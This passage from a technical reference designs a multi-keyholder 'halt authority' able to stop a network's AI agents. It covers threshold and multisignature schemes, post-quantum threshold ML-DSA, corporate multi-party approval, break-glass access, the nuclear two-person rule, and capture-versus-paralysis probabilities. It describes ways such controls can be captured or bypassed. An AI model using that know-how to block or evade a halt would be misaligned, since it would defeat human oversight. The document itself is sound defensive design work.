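BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, use no nonces and don't require a session. The signer maps the message to a point H(m) on an elliptic curve and raises it to the power of the private key s, giving H(m)^s. A receiver checks the result with a pairing, an operation that can compare two hidden exponents.

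To sign as a group, each keyholder computes H(m)^(s_i) alone and sends out the result. Anyone with k of these partial signatures can raise each to its weight λ_i and multiply them together. The exponents add up to s, so the product is the ordinary signature H(m)^s. *Crossroads* (2026), a design for moving assets between blockchains, specifies a combining step of this general kind, which returns either a finished signature or a list of the participants whose shares were invalid.

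This suits an emergency better than FROST does. Nobody has to choose the group in advance, and a keyholder who doesn't respond causes no delay as long as k others do. One keyholder can sign before boarding a flight and another an hour later, over whatever connection works. Silence Laboratories' *PQ Signatures MPC Friendliness and Necessary Endeavors*, a blog post from a company that develops threshold signing, describes BLS as "almost trivial" to split, with Schnorr the next easiest.

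The same independence creates a risk, because a keyholder cannot withdraw a partial signature after sending it. If three keyholders approved a halt on Monday and the fourth declined, somebody could keep the three approvals and look for a fourth in a later dispute. Each order should therefore name the incident and include an expiry time that the hosts enforce. This problem hardly arises with FROST, because its partial signatures are useless outside their session. Hosts also need software that can compute pairings, which is less common than software for Ed25519.

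### Replacing shares without replacing the key

An attacker who steals one share this year and two more next year would have three, enough to sign in the 3-of-5 example. Shamir pointed out that a dealer can prevent this by drawing a new curve through the same secret and handing out new shares. Keyholders can also replace the shares without a dealer. Each one creates a random curve that passes through 0 at x = 0 and gives every keyholder the curve's height at that keyholder's x value. Everyone then adds the heights they receive to their old share.

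If the added curves add up to 2x + x², the five shares change from 2, 3, 14, 1 and 15 to 5, 11, 12, 8 and 16. The first three still give 3·5 − 3·11 + 12 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17. A thief with the old shares of keyholders 1 and 2 and the new share of keyholder 3 would calculate 9, which is useless. The public key has not changed, so no host needs an update.

Keyholders can also transfer the key to a different group, which can have a different size and threshold. At least k of the current keyholders each use a new curve to split their weighted share, λ_i·s_i, among the new keyholders, and each new keyholder adds up the pieces received. If the university laboratory withdrew from the freight network, the others could appoint a successor within minutes, whereas changing a trust anchor means reaching every host.

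Both procedures depend on people deleting their old shares. Any k shares from before the change still produce the key, and the hosts would still accept its signatures. After enough departures, a group of former keyholders could halt the network even though none of them held office. Hosts also cannot detect a transfer. Four current keyholders could move the key to four employees of the shipping line, and every halt order would look the same as before. The companies would therefore need a contract that requires public notice of any transfer.

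### Knowing who signed

Suppose the keyholders halt the network because of a forged incident report, and the bank loses a day of payments. The bank will want to know who approved the order, but a FROST signature shows only that enough keyholders took part, and a BLS signature is the same whichever group of keyholders made it.

A multisignature, a set of separate signatures that the receiver counts, does identify the signers. Each host stores the seven keyholders' public keys and accepts an order that carries valid signatures from at least four keyholders. Keyholders can sign at different times, as with BLS, and don't need distributed key generation or special software.

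A threshold group could ask its coordinator to log partial signatures, but this is weaker evidence of who signed. Any k keyholders who pool their shares can calculate all the others. In the example, the shares 2, 3 and 14 determine the whole curve, including keyholder 4's share of 1. A dishonest group could therefore sign in the name of a keyholder who took no part. To avoid this, each keyholder could sign a separate approval with a personal key unrelated to the shared one. To require those approvals, however, the hosts would need every keyholder's personal public key, and the arrangement would then be a multisignature.

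Anonymity might make the laboratory quicker to approve a necessary halt, since the shipping line could not find out that it had signed. But the network can only dismiss a careless or corrupt keyholder if it can identify them, and the people harmed by a halt have a fair claim to know who ordered it. These reasons favour the multisignature for a halt authority. Its main drawback is that replacing a keyholder requires changing the list on every host. Neither method helps when signers misunderstand what they are approving, as thefts from shared cryptocurrency wallets show.

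### Threshold versions of post-quantum signatures

A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem and calculate the private key from a FROST or BLS public key. A trust anchor that stays on hosts for many years therefore needs a signature scheme that resists this attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised ML-DSA, which relies on hard problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

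ML-DSA resembles Schnorr in that the signer computes z = y + c·s, where y is the nonce, but y, s and z are now long lists of numbers that have to stay small. If z is too large, publishing it could leak information about the key, so the signer discards it and tries again. De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini (2026), in *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures*, explain why this is difficult for a group. Shamir's weights can be very large, which makes the partial results large too. The group also has to decide which attempts to discard without letting anyone see information from them.

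One solution, replicated secret sharing, works like the padlocks. The key is a plain sum of many pieces, so no weights are needed. Each piece goes to a different set of n − k + 1 keyholders, so any k keyholders together hold every piece. A six-of-eleven scheme needs 462 pieces, the number of locks in Shamir's puzzle, and each keyholder stores 252 of them.

*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a scheme called Mithril. Its signatures are 2.4 kB long and pass the standard ML-DSA check. In a test on machines in Taipei, Virginia and London, one attempt with four of six keyholders took about 0.75 seconds. Mithril's parameters are set so that at least half of all attempts succeed, which means a signature should usually take a second or two. The scheme is secure as long as fewer than k keyholders are corrupt.

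The padlock problem limits how many keyholders it can support, though. With seven keyholders, each may have to send about 6 MB per attempt, and with eight, about 70 MB. That would be too much for a busy payment system, but seven keyholders who sign a few orders a year could handle 6 MB.

*Quorus* (Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) removes the limit on the number of keyholders by running most of the signing procedure as a general-purpose joint computation on shared data. The protocol requires a majority of the participants to be honest. If only four of the freight network's seven keyholders were awake, it would withstand one corrupt keyholder among them, whereas Mithril would withstand three.

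Other teams changed the signature scheme to make signing easier to split among keyholders. Threshold Raccoon and Ringtail support up to 1,024 keyholders, but hosts need special software to verify their signatures. The table uses the comparison by Celi and colleagues. The Quorus figures are for five keyholders and exclude the preparation before signing.

| Scheme | Standard ML-DSA signature | Keyholders | Rounds | Data sent by each | Signature size |
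|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mithril | Yes | Up to 6 | 6 on average | 21–1,050 kB | 2.4 kB |
| Quorus | Yes | Any number | 23 or 79 on average | 1,500 or 705 kB | 2.4 kB |
| Threshold Raccoon | No | Up to 1,024 | 3 | 40 kB | 12.4 kB |
| Ringtail | No | Up to 1,024 | 2 | 613 kB | 13.4 kB |

De Sclavis and colleagues also cover signatures built only from hash functions. These are simple, but the known way to split their keys needs a trusted dealer, who would again know the whole key.

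The field is young, and one version of its most ambitious ML-DSA scheme has already been broken. *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) aimed to support any number of keyholders with only one or two rounds during signing. In July 2026, *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, 2026) showed that anyone watching the public messages during the two-round version's key generation could calculate every keyholder's share. The scheme used the same kind of public commitments as FROST. These commitments are safe where discrete logarithms are hard, but an observer can undo them with ordinary algebra when they use ML-DSA's public matrix.

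Kao and Chang revised the design, but in August Jo (2026) broke the fourth version in *A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4*. A corrupt coordinator working with k − 1 keyholders could make two groups sign with the same nonce, subtract one result from the other and obtain the key. The current version requires users to replace the key after about 16,000 signatures. A halt authority would never reach that number, but the first attack on the design needed only a recording of the key's creation.

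NIST is collecting designs like these but has not yet endorsed any. It published a second draft of its call for threshold schemes in March 2025 (NIST, 2025) and the final version, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), in January 2026. Teams first present previews, then submit complete packages with code and test results, which NIST and the public will analyse. According to NIST, the three rounds of previews ended on 13 October 2026 and produced 60 write-ups, including FROST, a threshold version of BLS, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS. By late November, NIST had not confirmed the deadlines for packages. The analysis will support a report on the submitted techniques and perhaps recommendations for later work, so a NIST standard for threshold signing is probably years away.

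A group that wants post-quantum halt orders sooner can use a multisignature. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) gives the size of the smallest ML-DSA signature as 2,420 bytes and lists checking each signer separately as one option for committees. Four such signatures total less than 10 kB. Celi and colleagues measured a verification time of about 0.03 milliseconds per signature on a laptop, so a host could check all four in about 0.12 milliseconds. A single compact signature is useful for blockchains because they store every signature permanently, but a host that receives a halt order once a year has little need for one.

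## Multi-party approval inside organisations

A company that runs its own systems can use software, rather than a divided key, to require several people to agree. Engineers call this multi-party approval or multi-party authorisation. Someone requests a risky action, and a policy service checks who may approve it and waits until enough of them agree. The action then runs, and the service logs who asked and who approved. In the freight example, an engineer at the manufacturer who wanted to halt its booking agents would file a request, and two colleagues would have to approve it before the hosts received the order.

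An attack on Stryker, a US medical technology company, led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) to urge organisations to require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping devices. On 11 March 2026, a week before CISA's advice, the attacker took over an administrator's account and created another with full privileges. The attacker then used Microsoft Intune, a program for managing company computers and phones, to erase nearly 80,000 devices in three hours, according to a source cited in Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*. Remote wiping is a normal feature of Intune, and someone who stole the right account could misuse a company-wide command to halt AI agents in the same way.

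### Three systems in use

The setting CISA recommended is part of Intune. According to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*, administrators cannot approve their own requests, however senior they are. After a colleague approves, the requester must select "Complete" before the request takes effect.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, introduced its multi-party approval service in 2025 to help companies recover their backups after losing control of their main account (AWS, 2025). Such a company can open a clean account and ask its approval team for access to a specially protected vault of backups. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* describes a second use, importing the root certificates of payment systems. The approval rule prevents one person from changing these trust anchors alone.

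*How Google protects its production services* describes Google's practice as of June 2024. An employee who needs access to a live service must give a business reason and get another authorised person's approval. For the more sensitive services, the reason must refer to an emergency in progress. Access usually lasts less than a day. Where possible, employees work through a program that offers only a fixed set of commands. The commands that Google considers risky, including shutting down a service, need a second person.

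| System | What needs approval | Who approves | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Intune | Device wipes, scripts, apps, changes to administrators' roles | One other administrator from a chosen group | The request expires after three days |
| AWS | Access to protected backups, import of payment root certificates | At least 2 people from a team of 3 to 20 | The request fails after 24 hours |
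| Google | Access to live services, risky commands | Another authorised employee | No access, except to escape a lockout |

### Who controls the approval software

Threshold signing enforces its quorum mathematically, so no administrator can lower it by editing a setting. In an approval system, however, an action needs only the policy service's permission, so people who control the service, its list of approvers or the approvers' accounts may be able to authorise it without the approvers' consent.

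AWS closed a gap of this kind in February 2026. Its approvers sign in through a separate identity service, whose administrators could reset an approver's credentials and then vote in that person's name. AWS now emails each approver a six-digit code, which they must enter within ten minutes for their vote to count (AWS, 2026). A dishonest identity administrator would therefore also need access to the approvers' mailboxes. The code adds less protection in the many companies where the same department runs logins and email.

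Approval software counts accounts, and one person may control several. The Stryker attacker had at least two. Intune would have required the approving account to belong to the approver group, and companies can also require approval for changes to administrators' roles. But an attacker who could create a fully privileged administrator might also have been able to add that account to the approver group. A second approval would have made the wipe harder, but how much harder depends on who could change the group.

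Approvers with separate accounts may still use equipment with the same weakness. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter on Google's security practice, point out that approvers in a large organisation often use the same kind of centrally managed workstation, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several. They suggest that the person making a very risky request should also confirm it on a specially secured phone. This protects against hacked workstations but not against a dishonest employee, who would confirm the request, so they combine it with a second person's approval.

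Administrators also need an active AWS approval team's consent to change its members or threshold, according to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*. Google requires peer review of the software that runs its live services, so that no employee acting alone can change the code to gain indirect access to user data. The approval software needs the same protection, because an engineer who could secretly change it could bypass the approvers.

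These weaknesses may be tolerable within one company, because its management already has the right to stop its agents. But if the cloud provider ran an approval service for all seven freight keyholders, its administrators might be able to order a halt alone, or prevent one, so the hosts should check the keyholders' signatures themselves. Approval software would still be useful inside each keyholder's organisation. The bank, for example, could require two of its officers to agree before it signs a halt order with its key.

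### When the approvers do not answer

AWS treats silence from approvers as a rejection. This default is sensible for opening a backup vault, where a mistaken approval could expose a company's last good copy of its data, but for a halt request it leaves the agents running. AWS advises that its service may not suit operations that must run immediately. Intune does not notify approvers of new requests, so Microsoft tells people with urgent requests to contact the approvers directly.

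Approval teams also lose active members as people change jobs or stop reading the emails. AWS classes approvers as inactive if they have missed two or more requests or can no longer sign in. Because a team must approve changes to itself, one that has lost too many members may be unable to vote in replacements. Since March 2026 administrators have been able to send a test request to see who responds, and AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends doing so every 90 days. The freight companies should run some of these tests at night, because a test on a weekday afternoon would tell them little about who would answer at three in the morning.

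Intune can also deadlock if a company requires approval for all changes to administrators' roles before it has given the approvers their own roles. Nobody can then approve the change that would make them approvers. Microsoft's remedy is to delete the approval rule, wait three to five minutes, assign the roles and create the rule again. Role changes need no second approval until the rule is restored.

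### Break-glass access

Organisations prepare for such failures with break-glass access, an emergency bypass whose use they record and review. The name comes from fire alarms behind glass. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a faulty update that makes the authorisation system lock out everyone, including the engineers who could repair it. They recommend limiting the bypass to the team responsible for keeping the service running, allowing it only from physically secured rooms, monitoring every use and testing the bypass regularly.

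For Google's most critical services, even emergency access needs another person's approval. One person may act alone only to get Google out of a lockout, using keys that Google stores offline on tamper-resistant hardware. Google logs a full transcript of each such session. A general exception for emergencies would be broader, because anybody could avoid the second approval by declaring an emergency.

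An emergency bypass weakens the approval rule even when there is no emergency, because an attacker can choose the easiest route. If a company requires three approvals for a halt but keeps an emergency password that lets one person order it, a thief needs only the password. Barrett and colleagues also warn that break-glass access can become an everyday occurrence and that audits can become a formality. They treat repeated use as a sign that engineers lack a safe, ordinary tool for the job, and suggest that teams review the past week's uses together. Colleagues can tell whether an action made sense, while a central security team is better placed to notice an attacker moving between departments.

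Reviewers also need a log that they can interpret. If the log shows only that an engineer opened a session with full control of a machine, reviewers cannot tell what the engineer did there, and a skilled insider can evade many methods of recording commands. A bypass limited to one action, such as halting a named group of agents, is easier to review and less useful to a thief.

Reviewing an action afterwards works best when people can still undo the harm. If a lone engineer halts the booking agents without good reason, the manufacturer can restart them and discipline the engineer. But if the engineer uses the bypass to make the hosts ignore halt orders, the agents may do serious damage before anybody reads the log. The manufacturer should therefore not allow both actions through the same bypass.

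### Approving without reading

Requiring more approvals adds little if people approve every request they receive. Barrett and colleagues describe engineers who feel unable to refuse a suspicious request from a manager, or from somebody standing over their desk. They advise organisations not to build an approval system until they are sure people can say no. Their advice comes from experience, and they give no figures on how often engineers approve requests they should have refused.

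Researchers have measured something similar in the courts, where police need a judge's approval for a search warrant. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, 2025) reports that judges approved 98% of requests eventually and over 93% at the first attempt. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, read and approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds. The study covered more than 33,000 warrants in Utah, according to KSL NewsRadio.

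A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because the police may have learned to submit only sound requests. The review times are more worrying. After accounting for length and complexity, the study suggests that judges did not read many of the approved warrants carefully or in full. An engineer may understand a colleague's request better than a judge understands a police investigation, but is also less independent of the person asking. If the second and third approvers always follow the first, requiring three approvals protects a company no better than requiring one.

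Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team after approving it, and independently auditing a share of all approvals. They also favour narrow requests. An approver can judge a request to halt forty named agents for an hour much more easily than a request for administrator access. But careful reading does not protect against an attacker who has altered what the approver's screen displays.

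### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The oldest full statement of the problem comes from nuclear weapons. A weapon must always work when the legitimate authority orders its use and must never work otherwise. These requirements can conflict because precautions against unauthorised use can also obstruct authorised use. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, credit Peter Feaver with naming this the "always/never" dilemma. The US military wrote its standards for controlling these weapons in 1960, and their substance had not changed when the Department of Defense announced a revised version. On the "never" side, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* limits the chance of a premature detonation in normal conditions to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.

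Under the two-person rule, at least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon. Each must understand the task well enough to detect a wrong or unauthorised action by the other. Someone who approves a request without understanding it would not meet that standard.

The launch procedure for Minuteman missiles prevents a single crew from either launching a missile or blocking an authorised launch. Each launch crew has two members, who must turn their keys at the same time. At the Delta One launch centre the switches were 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service, so one person could not reach both. Turning the keys sends only one vote, and a launch normally needs votes from two crews. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, written for the US Air Force, that several other crews can override a crew that tries to block an authorised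 launch, and that an aircraft can launch the missiles if the crews on the ground cannot.

Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to order a nuclear strike from the ability to carry it out. The two-person rule divides the ability between crew members, who do not decide whether a launch is wise. In the United States, the president alone has the authority. In *NC3 Decision Making* (2019), the historian Alex Wellerstein considers it dangerous to give one person that authority and reviews proposals to share it. One would require the president to get the consent of the next two people in the line of succession, unless they could not be reached within a reasonable time. That exception avoids paralysis, but in a halt authority it would give anyone who had captured one keyholder a reason to cut off the others.

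Wellerstein also warns that a small group may fall into groupthink, while members of a large one may each leave the responsibility to the rest. Requiring approval from two offices doesn't guarantee that two people will decide, because one person may hold both. China is believed to require orders from the heads of two committees, but one man headed both at the time of his study. In Israel, according to the information Wellerstein cites, the prime minister and the defence minister must agree, and another minister takes the second role if one person holds both posts. The freight network would need a similar rule in case one of its companies bought another.

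Missile crews train every month to check that an order is genuine and carry it out. The freight keyholders would have a harder task, because they would also have to judge whether the order is justified.

The freight companies' mistakes would usually be easier to reverse, however. Nobody can undo a nuclear strike, but the companies could restart their agents the next morning, so they can take risks for the sake of speed that would be reckless with a missile. This assumes that the halt pauses the agents and preserves their work. If it erases their data, as the Stryker attacker's command did, a needless halt could take weeks to repair.

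## Choosing how many keyholders must agree

The members of the freight network still have to decide how many of its seven keyholders must sign a halt order before the hosts obey it.

### Capture, blocking and n + 1

An attacker who wants to issue a wrongful halt order needs the help of k keyholders. Someone who wants to prevent a genuine halt needs enough refusals to leave only k − 1 keyholders who will sign, which takes a blocking group of n − k + 1. The two numbers always have the same total:

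k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1

With seven keyholders, the number needed for capture and the number needed for blocking always add up to eight. Under a 3-of-7 rule, capture takes three keyholders and blocking takes five. Under a 5-of-7 rule, capture takes five and blocking takes three. Each time k goes up by one, capture takes one more keyholder and blocking takes one fewer, so no choice of k improves both. Engineers have studied the same pair of numbers in equipment that can fail in two ways, such as relays that stick open or closed. *Optimal designs of (k,n-k+1)-out-of-n:F systems* (1991) is about choosing the best number of components for such a system.

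The threshold also determines who can veto a halt. The four companies lose business when the agents stop, and if k is four, they can block any halt by refusing together. If k is three, they cannot, but the cloud provider, the regulator and the laboratory can halt the network without the consent of any of the four companies.

### The chances of capture and paralysis

Suppose each keyholder is dishonest with probability p, independently of the others. "Dishonest" here includes a keyholder who is acting under threat or whose key a thief has copied. Suppose also that each keyholder can be reached, and will sign, in time with probability q. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The chance that at least k keyholders are dishonest is

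capture = sum of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) for i from k to n

and the chance that fewer than k will sign in time is

paralysis = sum of C(n, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(n − i) for i from 0 to k − 1.

For example, there are 35 ways to choose three keyholders from seven, so the probability that exactly three are dishonest is 35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴, or about 0.36%. Adding the probabilities of four, five, six and seven dishonest keyholders gives 0.38%. The table applies both formulas to seven keyholders.

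| k | Blocking group | Capture if p = 5% | Paralysis if q = 90% | Paralysis if q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 30% | 0.00001% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 6 | 4.4% | 0.0006% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.38% | 0.018% | 23% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.019% | 0.27% | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.0006% | 2.6% | 77% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.00001% | 15% | 94% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.00000008% | 52% | 99% |

These percentages, and any below without a named source, are this reference's own calculations, and the values of p and q are assumptions. Nobody has good data on either. *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) calls studies of how often people lose or leak their keys "critically missing".

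The capture column gives the chance that enough keyholders are dishonest, but they would still have to find one another and agree on a plan. The risk in the paralysis column recurs with every emergency.

The chance q that a given keyholder can take part depends mostly on how much notice keyholders get. IANA must be able to hold a root key ceremony at 30 days' notice, which is enough time for most people to arrange a trip. In an emergency at three in the morning, with damage growing by the minute, 50% may be optimistic. Even at 50%, a 5-of-7 rule would fail about three times out of four.

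### Weighing a wrongful halt against a failed one

To choose between the rows, the network has to compare the damage from each kind of failure. Let W be the loss if the halt authority is captured, and F the loss if the keyholders fail to act, multiplied by the number of emergencies expected over the same period. Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 prevents capture in the cases where exactly k keyholders are dishonest, but causes paralysis in the cases where exactly k will sign. The factor C(n, k) appears on both sides and cancels, so the higher threshold is better if

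W × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) > F × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k).

With p at 5% and q at 90%, a 4-of-7 rule is best if a failed halt and a wrongful halt cause equal losses. If a failed halt causes ten times the loss of a wrongful one, which is plausible for freight bookings, the best threshold is three. If a wrongful halt causes 200 times the loss of a failed one, as it might at a chemical plant, the best threshold is five. With q at 50%, the best threshold is two if the losses are equal, and if a failed halt causes ten times the loss, the network should let any one keyholder stop the agents.

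Economists have already solved this kind of problem. *Qualitative properties of profit-making k-out-of-n systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) characterises the best k when the two failures have different costs, and *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems* (Sah, 1990) derives a formula for it. Both assume identical, independent components.

*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a bitcoin owner who fears both theft and being locked out. If the threshold is written as a fraction, τ = k/n, the owner can reach enough keys with probability 1 − aτ²/2, and an attacker can with probability 1 − bτ²/2. Here a and b measure how quickly the owner's and the attacker's chances fall as the threshold rises. The best fraction is √((b − a)/(ab)). With a = 1 and b = 2.5, as in an example from the paper, this is 0.77, which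 lies between five and six keys out of seven.

They conclude that better usability and better security both justify a higher threshold. The table supports this for usability, since raising q from 50% to 90% with equal losses moves the best threshold from two to four. It does not support it for security, since lowering p from 5% to 1% with q at 90% drops the best threshold from four to three. The results differ because better security in their formula means a larger b, which makes each increase in the threshold more effective against the attacker, whereas in the table it means that keyholders are more honest. A low threshold is then already safe, so the network can make halting easier.

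In Eyal's model, a key can be lost, leaked to an attacker while the owner keeps it, or stolen, so that the attacker gains it and the owner loses it. The model suits a halt authority well because a corrupt keyholder, who might sign a wrongful halt and also refuse to sign a genuine one, resembles a stolen key. When theft is the only danger, Eyal finds that adding a key to an odd number of keys brings no improvement. This is because the number of keys needed to force a wrongful halt and the number needed to block a genuine one add up to n + 1. With seven keyholders and k = 4, an attacker needs four keys to do either. With eight keyholders, the total is nine, so one of the two takes at most four.

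For four keys with a small risk of theft and similar risks of loss and leakage, the best rule Eyal found accepts either one particular key with any other, or the remaining three together. This is equivalent to giving that particular key two votes and requiring three of the five votes. If a merger left the freight network with six keyholders, it could restore an odd number of votes by giving one member two, though the others might object to that member's extra power.

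### The DNS root's one-in-a-million goal

IANA aims to keep the chance of a colluding group below one in a million, assuming that 5% of the people in trusted roles are dishonest. The formulas let us check whether the required combinations of people meet this goal. The table gives the chance, per million, that a complete colluding group exists at one site.

| Who would have to collude | Chance per million |
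|---|---|
| 3 of 7 Crypto Officers | 3,757 |
| The same, plus 1 of 2 controllers for each of the two safes | 36 |
| The same, plus 1 of 2 administrators and 1 of 2 internal witnesses | 0.34 |
| The same, but with 4 administrators and 4 witnesses to choose from | 1.2 |
| 5 of 7 Recovery Key Share Holders, without the staff guarding the backup | 6.0 |
| The same, plus an administrator, a witness and an equipment safe controller, from 2 of each | 0.006 |

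The Crypto Officers' quorum is therefore far from enough by itself. If a staff role has two members, the probability that at least one is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, so each such role cuts the risk to about a tenth. Four of these roles together cut it by a factor of about 11,000. With two members in each role, the full routes to the key meet the goal, but the five-of-seven recovery rule would miss it if the shares were the only barrier.

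Whether the signing route passes depends on how the sites are staffed. The minimum of two administrators and two internal witnesses per site comes from the *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (Schlyter, Ljunggren and Lamb, 2010). IANA now prefers a total of four people in each role and allows the same people to serve both sites. If each site has its own pair in each role, the chance of a complete group at either site is 0.68 per million. If all four administrators and all four witnesses serve both sites, it is about 2.5 per million. The additional staff make ceremonies easier to hold but give a conspirator more people to recruit.

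These figures assume that each person uses only their assigned access. Four dishonest staff could drill open the deposit boxes without the officers, and the probability that such a group exists is 90 per million. The figures also depend on the assumed rate of dishonesty. Raising it from 5% to 10% increases the risk on the signing route about a hundredfold, from 0.34 to 33 per million.

Requiring several roles also makes it more likely that someone needed will be absent. If everyone had a 90% chance of attending, the seven officers would fail to supply three people only 0.018% of the time. But each staff role would be unfilled 1% of the time, and the chance of lacking at least one required person would be about 4%. IANA can manage this because it employs the staff and sets the date well in advance. A halt authority that copied the extra roles would need someone awake in each of them during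 an emergency.

### When one cause affects several keyholders

All the calculations so far assume that keyholders fail independently. Suppose instead that a single cause, such as a flaw in software they all use, compromises every keyholder with probability c. If P is the capture risk from independent dishonesty, the total becomes

c + (1 − c) × P.

No threshold can bring the capture risk below c. With c at 1%, the risk is 1.37% for a 3-of-7 rule and 1.0006% for a 5-of-7 rule. Requiring five signatures instead of three therefore cuts the risk by about a quarter, whereas without the shared cause it would have made capture more than 600 times less likely. The higher threshold still increases the network's risk of paralysis by the full amount.

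This makes the goal very demanding for the root key. At the minimum staffing, IANA could meet it only if the chance of one cause compromising everyone on the signing route were below about 0.66 in a million. Nobody could establish such a figure from experience. A cause that affected only the staff would raise the risk less, because IANA requires the Crypto Officers to come from organisationally separate parties. If the staff did not use a drill, a 1% chance that something corrupted all four staff roles at once would raise the risk to about 38 per million, which is well above the goal but far below 1%.

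The same formula applies to paralysis. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) requires electronically controlled doors to stay locked in a power failure. If an outage outlasted the backup batteries, which must run for at least 30 minutes, all seven officers could be locked out and unable to sign. The second site protects against this in a way that a lower threshold would not. For a halt authority, ambiguous evidence may stop all the keyholders at once. If there is a 10% chance that the first reports are too ambiguous for anybody to approve a halt, the chance of paralysis is at least 10% at every threshold.

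Some causes affect only part of the group. Suppose three of the freight keyholders use the same model of signing device, and an attacker finds a way to control it. Under a 3-of-7 rule, the attacker can halt the network with this flaw alone. Under a 4-of-7 rule, the attacker also needs one of the other four keyholders, and there is a 19% chance that at least one of them is dishonest. Under a 5-of-7 rule, the attacker needs two of those four, and the chance falls to 1.4%. The threshold should therefore be larger than the largest set of keyholders with a shared weakness. The blocking group should also be larger than that set, or the same flaw could stop a genuine halt. If m keyholders share a weakness, both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2m + 1. With seven keyholders, k = 4 satisfies both conditions for a set of three.

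Published models mostly leave out these dependencies. Eyal assumes independent faults and lists two employees defecting together as a case for future work. Ray and Saraswathi treat the owner's and the attacker's chances as independent, but in an online discussion of *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* they concede that the two are linked because both depend on the same set of keys. Research on computers that must agree on a shared record has the same gap. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) proposes using monitoring data to estimate each machine's changing risk of failure, but describes modelling correlated failures as an open challenge. The freight network could measure q with unannounced drills. It has no comparable way to measure c, so looking for shared suppliers, employers and software would be more useful than calculating precise capture risks.

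### Ways to improve both risks

**More keyholders.** Adding keyholders raises the n + 1 total, so both capture and blocking can become harder. Ray and Saraswathi treat 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent because the fraction is the same, and leave the differences to later research. With p at 5% and q at 90%, moving from 2-of-3 to 4-of-6 cuts the chance of capture from 0.73% to 0.009% and the chance of paralysis from 2.8% to 1.6%. A 6-of-11 rule lowers them further, to 0.0006% and 0.03%. As the group grows, both risks shrink if the required fraction lies between p and q. If each keyholder has only a 50% chance of answering in time, a rule requiring a bare majority of an odd-sized group will fail to reach its threshold half the time, whatever the group's size. A 4-of-11 rule still beats 3-of-7 on both risks in that case, with a 0.16% chance of capture and an 11% chance of paralysis.

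New keyholders need not be as reliable as the existing ones. In one of Eyal's comparisons, seven keys with a 3% chance of loss each were about ten times safer than three keys with a 1% chance, when every key also had a 1% chance of theft. This again assumes that keys are lost or stolen independently, so four more keyholders from the shipping line's subsidiaries would not add much protection.

**Faster contact** reduces paralysis without changing the threshold. Under a 4-of-7 rule, raising q from 50% to 90% cuts paralysis from 50% to 0.27%. One way to raise q is for each of the seven organisations to appoint a second officer who can sign on its behalf. If each officer independently has a 50% chance of answering in time, the organisation's chance rises to 75% and paralysis falls to 7%. However, an attacker can now corrupt either officer, so capture becomes about 13 times as likely, at 0.25%.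 Better alarms and a paid night shift would raise q without giving anyone else the power to sign.

**A threshold that changes with time.** Ray and Saraswathi find that a bitcoin owner should usually start with a high threshold and lower it later, because people lose keys over the years. If attackers gain access to keys much faster than the owner loses them, the threshold should rise instead. A halt authority could lower its threshold over minutes, accepting three signatures if a request for four went unanswered. But an attacker who controlled three keyholders could then get a request approved by cutting off the others. The proposed exception for unreachable successors to the US president has a similar weakness.

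**Different thresholds for different powers.** Halting freight agents is usually less dangerous than restarting them wrongly, so the network could require three signatures to halt and more to resume. With a threshold of four for resuming, the four honest keyholders could restart the agents even if the other three were dishonest, and the risk of a wrongful restart would be 0.019%. A threshold of five would lower that risk to 0.0006%, but three dishonest keyholders could then halt the network and block a restart.

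## Replacing a key that everyone trusts: the 2018 and 2026 root rollovers

Whatever threshold the freight companies choose, a halt order works only on hosts that hold the right public key. That key will eventually have to change, because someone steals the matching private key, the algorithm grows weak, or the keyholders want to limit the time an attacker has to work on it. Replacing a trusted key is called a rollover. IANA has replaced the DNS root's KSK twice, in October 2018 and October 2026. Each time, validating resolvers worldwide had to get the new key from people who had no list of the resolvers and no authority over them.

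| Step | First rollover | Second rollover |
|---|---|---|
| IANA generates the new key | 27 October 2016 | 26 April 2024 |
| The root's list of keys first includes it | 11 July 2017 | 11 January 2025 |
| Resolvers can start to trust it | 10 August 2017 | 10 February 2025 |
| The new key starts signing | 11 October 2018, a year late | 11 October 2026 |
| IANA revokes the old key | 11 January 2019 | Planned for 11 January 2027 |
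| IANA starts deleting the old key from its HSMs | 16 May 2019 | Planned for 29 April 2027 |

### How a resolver learns a new key

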